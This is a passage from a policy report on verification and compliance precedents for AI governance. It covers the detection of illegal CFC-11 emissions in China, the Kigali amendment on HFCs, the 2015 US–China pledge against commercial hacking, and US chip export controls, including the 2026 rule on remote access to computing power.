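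Old foam was an unlikely source. It would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The United States should also have been among the first countries to demolish buildings full of CFC foam, yet its emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

A second team, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), looked for the source of the emissions in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to the Asian mainland to record separate plumes of pollution. The team simulated how the wind had carried each plume and worked out which pattern of emissions best fit the readings. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of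 Shandong and Hebei provinces, as the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

The air samples could not show who was using CFC-11. Reporters from the *New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers using it, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

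CFC-11 emissions then fell by an estimated 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the violation (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*). Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall since 2014–2017, with a wide margin of error, so factories elsewhere had probably been breaking the ban too.

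The timing supports the view that exposure and enforcement ended most of the violation, but Chinese inspectors found far too little illegal production in 2018 and 2019 to explain the measured emissions. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, one of them used to make CFC-11, had also started to fall one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the inspections began, perhaps because of earlier local crackdowns or because they expected to be caught.

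Much of the illegal gas is still in the walls of buildings. Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories secretly made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and that the amount stored in foam and equipment had grown by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes by 2020. These ranges are wide because monitoring stations detect only the gas that escapes into the air.

### Why this violation was easier to end

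The CFC-11 almost certainly came from private firms that were breaking Chinese law to save money on foam, whereas the Soviet and Syrian governments had themselves ordered the violations that inspectors were looking for. The Chinese government gained little from the firms' cheating and stood to lose its reputation in a treaty under which other countries had paid to convert its factories, so the other members did not need to threaten trade sanctions.

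Monitoring also avoided the transparency–security trade-off, because the stations stood outside China and their readings disclosed nothing about the country except its emissions.

But the stations don't cover the whole world. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that global emissions of HCFC-141b, another controlled gas, rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year, while emissions in the regions that the stations could observe seemed, if anything, to fall. Those regions produced only about 30% of the total, and the researchers could not find the source of the rise. If no station had been downwind of the CFC-11 plants, other governments would have known that someone was violating the ban, but not which country to ask about it.

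Detection was also slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, and the first study appeared five years later. That was soon enough because the gas does its damage over decades.

### A stalled negotiation over HFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs and their first substitutes, called HCFCs, with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. More than 110 countries eventually supported the idea, but China, India and Brazil blocked it, arguing that a treaty on ozone had no authority over greenhouse gases.

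Melanie Hart, then an analyst at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, thought the legal argument was largely a cover for industrial interests. Hart (2013), in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, points out that China's state-owned chemical companies had invested heavily in HFC plants, which they could not convert to make anything else. The environment ministry, which led China's delegation, was too weak to overrule them. A stronger agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), controlled climate policy and did not want to hand HFCs over to an ozone treaty.

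On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together to "phase down the production and consumption of HFCs", using the Montreal Protocol among other means. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) contains the agreement, a one-sentence political commitment with no dates or quantities. It keeps HFCs within the UN climate treaty for accounting and reporting. Hart believes the NDRC would not have agreed without this link. On 6 September, the two presidents called for a contact group, or formal negotiating group, to discuss issues including an amendment.

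The presidents did not get their contact group in 2013. At the members' meeting in Bangkok that October, India led several developing countries in blocking it, according to C2ES, a US climate think tank. India accepted HFC limits under the protocol in September 2014, but Saudi Arabia and a few others were still resisting in April 2015, HuffPost reported from another meeting in Bangkok. The contact group started work in November 2015, 26 months after the presidents had asked for it.

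The members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, just before seven in the morning on 15 October 2016, after a last-day meeting between the US secretary of state, John Kerry, and India's environment minister, Anil Dave. It sets three main schedules:

| Countries | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | none | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2024 | 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
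| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

### What the bilateral deal contributed

In The Wire China's *The Climate Contest* (2021), Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, a US organisation that works on relations with Asia, traces "the kernel of success for Kigali" to the Sunnylands summit. The most detailed test of that view is *Growing Apart* (2023) by Shiming Yang, a political scientist who observed later meetings of the protocol and interviewed delegates. Yang finds that Chinese industry had started to adapt well before the summit. In 2011 the European Union banned the main HFC coolant in new car models, and Chinese exporters could see that other rich markets would follow. By the end of 2012 several Chinese chemical companies had made deals with DuPont, Honeywell or other foreign firms to produce newer chemicals. Months before the summit, the NDRC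 was also warning the industry that limits on HFCs were coming.

The summit still mattered. Chinese companies were preparing for limits but wanted them to come later, and the announcement surprised them. A Chinese scientist who worked on ozone policy told Yang, "We knew it was coming, but we did not know it came so soon". Industry reports from 2014 to 2016 mostly favoured a freeze in the late 2020s, or at least after 2024, but in Kigali the government accepted 2024. Industry's position can explain why China was able to move, but not why it moved in 2013 or went further than its companies wanted. Since Beijing also had its own plans to limit greenhouse gases, the summit was probably the occasion for the change and only part of the cause.

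The deal also split the opposition. Until 2013 China had supported about half of India's interventions in the talks, but at the Bangkok meeting that October it supported none. Without the support of China, which made about two-thirds of the world's HFCs, India could no longer claim to speak for the main producers in the developing world. Yang's interviewees said Indian companies and officials had begun to worry about missing out on markets, technology and money.

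The United States also held bilateral talks with India three months after Sunnylands, but the resulting joint statement on HFCs achieved little because the Indian government was not ready to act on it. India promised only to consider limits, and within weeks it was blocking the contact group. Its manufacturers sold mainly at home, so they had less reason than China's to follow foreign rules. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's weakened government also could not overrule the ministries that objected. India changed course only after Narendra Modi took office in 2014 and the United States linked possible investment in Indian power supply to progress on climate.

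Money helped, but it does not explain the timing, because the Multilateral Fund had existed since 1990. Its main effect may have come earlier. Between 2011 and 2013 Chinese air-conditioner makers secured $53.5 million from the fund and used most of it to switch production lines from HCFCs directly to propane. These companies had less to lose from a limit on HFCs. In September 2016 donors pledged another $80 million, according to IISD (2016), a small sum compared with the expected cost of the amendment. The protocol's technical panel estimated that the North American schedule would cost the fund $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion by 2050. The slower schedule that India wanted would have cost almost three times as much and avoided only about a third of the emissions, because more factories would have installed HFC equipment before having to replace it.

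The bilateral deal probably brought the amendment forward by some years, because it removed China, the largest producer, from the group of opponents. Export markets were already closing, and a fund was ready to pay for conversions. The deal would have achieved much less without the treaty, which supplied the binding schedule and the means of checking it. American companies were also among the main makers of the new substitutes, so Washington was asking China to accept a rule that suited US industry.

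Compliance is still imperfect. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, and the amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, published in December 2024, puts eastern China's emissions at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, down from 8,000 in 2018. Global emissions were still higher than they would have been if countries had destroyed the gas as promised.

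### Which of these advantages AI has

AI most resembles CFCs in having few producers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and even fewer make the most advanced chips, so a government can find the firms it would need to regulate. But anyone who obtains a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model, whereas making CFCs from a stolen formula required a chemical plant.

A factory that makes CFC-11 cannot stop some of the gas from escaping, and the wind carries it to instruments in other countries. AI has no equivalent of this gas. Large data centres consume power and give off heat, but neither reveals what their chips are computing. How well outsiders could detect a forbidden training run is a separate technical question. A five-year delay would also be far too long for a model that anyone can copy in an afternoon.

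For some uses of AI, a model without a dangerous capability is a good substitute for one that has it. A company that wants help with its accounts loses little if its model cannot design a virus, so developers could remove that ability with little effect on most customers. Substitutes are harder to find for models that detect software flaws, because attackers and defenders want the same skill. A limit on general ability would take away what customers are paying for.

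The gains from cheating differ even more between CFCs and AI. A foam maker that used CFC-11 saved a little on each batch, and its own country also suffered from the damage to the ozone layer. A state that secretly kept a powerful AI system might gain a military advantage over rivals that had given theirs up. A conversion fund or the threat of losing an export market may not be enough to deter it.

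## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

At the Sunnylands summit in June 2013, President Obama confronted President Xi about Chinese hackers who were stealing trade secrets from American companies. On 25 September 2015, at the White House, the two presidents announced that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets for the benefit of its own firms. Both governments kept their hackers and tools, and gave up only this one use of them. The pledge is the closest precedent for a US–China limit on the use of a software capability.

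### What the pledge covered

The pledge, set out in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), is a one-sentence political commitment. Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The words "knowingly" and "intent" leave room for denial, because a government can say that it knew nothing about the hackers or that it took the files for national security. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama told reporters that he understood this, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

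The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage, because the United States wanted its own intelligence agencies to remain free to conduct it (The Diplomat, 2018). For example, the pledge would not have forbidden a breach that the US government discovered earlier in 2015, in which hackers, probably Chinese, copied the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency.

Commercial spying is hard to separate from spying for national security. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) points out that a stolen weapon design strengthens an army but also earns money for the manufacturer, and that stolen medical research can improve military medicine. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, note that the pledge might not protect defence contractors or firms whose technology has both civilian and military uses. These are among the companies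 a rival state most wants to hack.

The pledge required more of China than of the United States, which said it already did not spy for commercial gain. Chinese officials had called the American distinction between spying for commercial gain and spying for national security hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The pledge appeared to be the first time China accepted the distinction, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015).

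The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases. Ministers would hold a dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well they did so, and a hotline would handle disputes over particular cases. The ministers' delegations met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on guidelines for requests and rehearsed joint responses. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the hotline was working by August 2016. These channels were better suited to crimes that both governments wanted to stop than to state hacking, since one of the Chinese agencies in the dialogue was the Ministry of State Security, whose officers the United States later charged with hacking. The two governments would again combine a dialogue with an incident channel in 2026, for AI.

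### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit had been stealing from companies for years. This gave the US government public evidence to cite, but Snowden's leaks soon weakened its position. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and others. It was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with this kind of hacking. China was unlikely to hand the officers over, so the charges mainly showed how much the Americans could prove.

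Sanctions could do more serious harm. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of anyone who stole trade secrets by hacking. By late summer, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's state visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. China also reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request. By mid-October the United States had not sanctioned anyone under the order, but Obama had said publicly that he would keep it available and that the question was whether words would be "followed by actions".

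### Other states adopt the norm

Within two months of the agreement, Britain made a similar one with China, and the G20, which includes Russia and Brazil, accepted the norm against commercial hacking. China later made similar deals with Australia and Canada. The United States had not proposed the rule to a UN expert group earlier in 2015, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat. As with HFCs, a bilateral deal won over an important opponent. But HFC negotiators could use the Montreal Protocol to turn a promise into a schedule with reporting rules, while the hacking norm remained a set of political commitments.

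Mussington (2015), in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, saw a drawback in the British deal. If Western countries each sought their own arrangements with China for economic reasons, they would be less likely to act together against a breach.

### Counting the intrusions

The agreement had no verification mechanism. Mussington complained that the two sides had not even defined the borderline cases, and suggested that private security companies might supply the missing data.

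FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) covers 72 groups that the company, which by then owned Mandiant, believed to be based in China or to support Chinese interests. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and its monitoring of customers' networks. FireEye found 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on networks in the United States.

The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but found only 13 breaking into American, European and Japanese companies between September 2015 and June 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the summit, according to the Reuters story carried by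 NDTV.

If each of the 262 intrusions were counted only once over the 40 months, the average would be between six and seven a month. The peak of more than 70 makes sense only if each monthly count includes every intrusion still under way, so that one lasting a year is counted 12 times. Such a count also falls when companies find and remove hackers, so some of the decline may reflect better defence after the publicity of 2013.

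Companies often discover a break-in months or years later, so counts for the most recent months tend to be too low. The blog emptywheel raised this problem and also objected that FireEye did not show where the decline occurred. Late discovery probably exaggerates the fall in early 2016, but it does not explain well a decline that started two years before publication.

More seriously, the count mixes forbidden hacking with permitted espionage. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group broke into an American technology company and began collecting data about navigation software, probably to take the data out of the network. Such software is useful to both airlines and air forces. FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify cases like this without knowing who used the data afterwards. The count is good evidence that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but it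 cannot show how often China broke the pledge.

### The return of the hackers

US agencies did not agree at first on whether China was still complying. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was supporting hacking to steal trade secrets. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

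By November the accusations were firmer. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) collects reports from several security companies. CrowdStrike reported that Chinese state hacking had increased in pace and volume, and FireEye that dormant groups had become active again. In a Carbon Black survey, 68% of specialists who respond to break-ins named China as the source of attacks, a larger share than for any other country. The survey is weak evidence, because it measures opinions about who was attacking and includes espionage that the pledge allowed.

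The indictments are more specific, but some of them have little to do with the pledge. In October 2018 prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers and eight others with a hacking campaign against 13 companies. Among other things, the hackers wanted the design of a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build its own. This was clearly commercial hacking, but the charges covered 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge. Another case that month concerned an intelligence officer who had cultivated an employee of an American engine maker. The pledge covers only hacking, so it doesn't prohibit stealing secrets through insiders.

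Two other cases are better examples of commercial hacking after the pledge. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. The thefts from Trimble happened in the months after the pledge, although the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering them. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10, which they said worked with the Ministry of State Security. The group had reached many victims at once by breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers, and its campaign had continued into 2018.

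Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", according to Bloomberg. But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. In 2024 a US review of the tariffs on China found that China's unfair technology practices, including hacking, had continued and in some respects worsened.

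### Why did the intrusions fall?

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The pledge and the threat of sanctions restrained China for a time | a fall around the summit, mainly in commercial theft from the United States; a return when relations worsened |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption drive disrupted the hackers | a fall that began with the reforms and affected many countries and kinds of target; a return under new management |
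| Hackers became harder to detect | a fall only in recorded intrusions; later discoveries of thefts from the quiet years |

The decline began before the pledge, so the pledge cannot be the only cause. Wider American pressure fits the timing better, since the count began to fall soon after the indictment of May 2014. But Xi was reorganising the same hackers at the time. He took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign was stopping officers from using state resources for private business. At the end of 2015 he brought the army's cyber units together in a new Strategic Support Force. These reforms took years, so they explain the sharp drop in the summer of 2015 less well. FireEye suspected that someone had ordered a pause to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

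The hackers' later targets also suggest that diplomacy played a part. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, and attacks in South-East Asia also increased. If the hackers had merely been in disarray, they would not have been so busy elsewhere. However, FireEye found a decline across 25 other countries as well as the United States, which is consistent with the reforms being the cause. FireEye did not publish monthly counts for each country, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

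Greater stealth can explain only part of the fall. Dozens of groups would have had to become stealthier at about the same time, and FireEye saw no coordinated change in their methods. One group, for example, used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. But by 2018 Chinese hackers were using generic tools that left few distinctive traces, and the APT10 case revealed thefts during the supposed lull.

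Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned to move commercial spying from the army's easily detected hackers to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, and taken diplomatic credit for the lull during the change. Alternatively, they suggest, China may have resumed hacking because the Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions left it little to gain from restraint. The dates favour the first account, though the trade war may have made the hacking worse. CrowdStrike's technology chief said in September 2018 that the increase in Chinese hacking had been under way for a year and a half, which means it began more than a year before the first of those tariffs.

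Scott Harold of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that many observers in 2016 suspected China had changed its tactics only temporarily. China had never admitted to commercial hacking, so it could resume without publicly changing its policy. American pressure and Xi's reforms most likely combined to reduce the number of crude break-ins. The pledge probably prolonged the lull, but it did not end the theft.

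### Enforcement without inspectors

The United States enforced the pledge by tracing break-ins and threatening to punish those responsible. The evidence was on the victims' own computers, so investigators did not have to enter sites in China. This avoided the transparency–security trade-off, much as air-monitoring stations outside China did for CFC-11.

Investigators identify a hacking group by combining many small clues, such as the language settings in its software, its working hours, the servers it uses and the information it looks for. A group can fake any one of these, but hackers who run long campaigns tend to make mistakes. AI may weaken some of these clues, because an AI agent can work at any hour and rewrite its tools for each victim.

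Private companies were useful because they could publish what intelligence services prefer to keep secret. They also sell protection against hackers, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes FireEye's report of a steep decline in hacking more credible.

To prove a breach of the pledge, investigators must show who broke in and that the stolen files were meant to help a company. A ban on all hacking of private firms would have been easier to check, but it would have barred the United States from spying on foreign companies for security reasons. As with other limits on behaviour, the evidence also appears only after the harm, when a company can remove the hackers from its network but cannot get its secrets back.

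The threat of sanctions worked best when China could avoid them by changing its behaviour. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports in response to four complaints, one of which was hacking, so China could not expect to have the tariffs lifted just by stopping the hackers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this makes cheating more attractive because a state loses less by it. Segal and Laskai proposed sanctions on the particular companies that profit from stolen secrets, imposed jointly with other countries whose firms had been robbed. Such sanctions would give a company a reason to stop using stolen secrets.

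## Chip export controls and the bilateral deals behind them

The sanctions the United States threatened over hacking would have punished Chinese companies for secrets they had already stolen. With AI, the US government has tried to act earlier, by withholding the chips companies need to build the most capable models. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

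Chips are easier to control than dangerous capabilities because few companies make them, while banning a capability directly would require a way to test for it in a rival's secret models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are also bulky in the quantities that matter, whereas a stolen model fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, and even 750 of Nvidia's H100s fill about 95 servers, which weigh about 12 tonnes and draw about a megawatt of power.

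BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest chip rule, justifies the controls on the grounds that computing power lets a rival train and run models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Chip export controls are a crude substitute for banning capabilities, because the chips that could train a model to break into computers are also used to translate documents and recommend videos. Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware, so the controls can delay a capability but can't keep it out of reach for good. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a country with a fixed number of chips could do after three years what would once have taken eight times as many.

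### The Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines

The obvious forum for a wider agreement was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept a common list of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members change the list by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block changes. Even without Russia, the arrangement would have been a poor tool against China, because its founding document rules out targeting any state or group of states, each member decides for itself which exports to license, and Taiwan is not a member.

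The list did help stop one sale. It already included ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed a sale to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse before ASML had delivered the machine.

The American controls of October 2022 went well beyond the Wassenaar list, and the United States adopted them alone. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that their long-term effect would depend heavily on whether places such as Japan, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan followed. Chinese factories could still buy older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines from ASML and a range of other equipment from Japan.

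In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that their governments did not publish. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced DUV machines in September, but neither country's rules named China.

Agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands was enough because most of the essential chipmaking machines came from those three countries. Washington could also put pressure on the other two through its "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. Machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example, contain American parts. In December 2024 BIS extended this claim to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *US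 Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It exempted chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which by then had their own controls.

The months between the understanding and the new rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. In August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, released a phone with a more advanced processor than the American controls were meant to allow. SMIC had apparently made the processor on DUV machines. The ban on EUV machines worked better, because the Dutch stopped the first machine before it reached China.

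### Supply in exchange for restraint

A supplier can also sell a technology on condition that the buyer gives something up. The United States did this with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2009. The UAE wanted nuclear power stations, and American law requires a cooperation agreement before US companies can export reactors or fuel. In the legally binding agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or to reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium. If it breaks this promise, the United States may end the cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied.

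Such a ban is easier to check than the uranium accounts of Argentina and Brazil. The UAE also gave up little by accepting it, since the country had no enrichment or reprocessing plants and could buy fuel abroad. A South Korean company later built four reactors there, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. American officials called the agreement a "gold standard", but Saudi Arabia refused for years to accept the same terms.

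In May 2025 President Trump visited both countries and announced AI deals. The United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to keep US technology from being diverted. It also committed to making matching investments in US AI infrastructure (Mondaq, *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, 2026). G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had already promised to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

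Saudi Arabia's deal centred on Humain, a new state-backed AI company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In its announcement, the department mentioned "rigorous" security and reporting requirements but did not specify them.

BIS clarified the conditions for the UAE in July 2026, when it moved the country into a group made up mostly of close US allies. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows AI chips to go to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every user have prior approval. Emirati government agencies have this approval. So do G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). G42 and Core42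 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. BIS judges applicants partly on their record of complying with export rules.

Little is public about whether anyone has kept to these conditions. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and the July rule includes praise for the country's efforts against smuggling but no figures for chips delivered, inspections or breaches. The rule also bases the new status on reasons to reward an ally: the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Neither is evidence that the country's data centres are secure.

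Freifeld points out that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Officials had argued over earlier licences for G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Such a tie would matter a great deal because no body like the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the chip deals, and the US government alone decides whether the UAE has met its conditions.

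The UAE gave up a capability of its own in 2009, but in 2025 it agreed mainly to keep American technology away from others and remained free to train whatever models it liked. The chip deals therefore resemble a ban on transferring technology more than a limit on AI. They still give Washington lasting influence, because chips become outdated within a few years and the buyer must come back for new ones.

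### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A 2023 rule forbade unlicensed exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify whether this covered rented chips.

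Enforcement also weakened for a time. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS closed that opening a year later but did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they had received. The number of chips exported in the meantime is unknown.

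The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). It applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS calculates the TPP of a chip as

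TPP = 2 × M × b

where

- M is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second;
- b is the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

An H100 can carry out about 989.5 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, which means that the 758th chip crosses the threshold. With newer chips it takes fewer, as National Law Review calculates:

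| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

If 758 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. On 16-bit numbers, which many developers use for training, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are close to 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 758-H100 limit thus leaves room for ordinary business use, but a Chinese company that stayed below it would take a very long time to train a leading model. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy without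 a licence.

Data centres that share their workload as a single system count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. It could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Those chips would be hard to combine for one large training run, but the company could still use them to answer users' questions with a finished model. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there aren't exported.

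BIS now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Other countries that tolerate evasion could face the same requirement, or restrictions on their exports to the United States.

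Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule keeps the list of approved recipients for the UAE. But approved recipients must still follow BIS's restrictions on particular uses, including the new limit on data centres. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence but would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

### What data centres have to do

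Private companies have to do much of the monitoring. A chip supplier must obtain evidence that the data centre has checked its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide that evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers also have to look beyond the immediate customer. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, it counts as renting them "for" the Chinese company.

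If a data centre begins renting out more than the permitted amount after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported them. Centres already doing so before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). BIS decides case by case and does not automatically refuse centres that exceed the threshold.

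Ownership checks reveal who uses a data centre but not what they compute, so they largely avoid the transparency–security trade-off. However, one exemption brings the trade-off back by letting Chinese companies rent any amount of computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media. Suppliers must report these arrangements to BIS, but someone would have to inspect the customer's work to be sure that it never trains a chatbot on the same chips.

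BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In 2024, analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was barred from using TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out how these factories should check their customers. The November rule removes some of the ways a factory could show that a chip was harmless. It also affects allies, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that don't already have approval.

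### Doubts about legal authority

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose all parts of its interim final rule on remote access without that legislation.

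BIS treats a chip as "transferred" when its use changes from a permitted to a forbidden one, even if the chip never moves. This reading has some basis in the export regulations, which already define a transfer within a country to include a change of use or user. The definition supports conditions on how a buyer uses American hardware more strongly than it supports requiring a licence to rent that hardware out.

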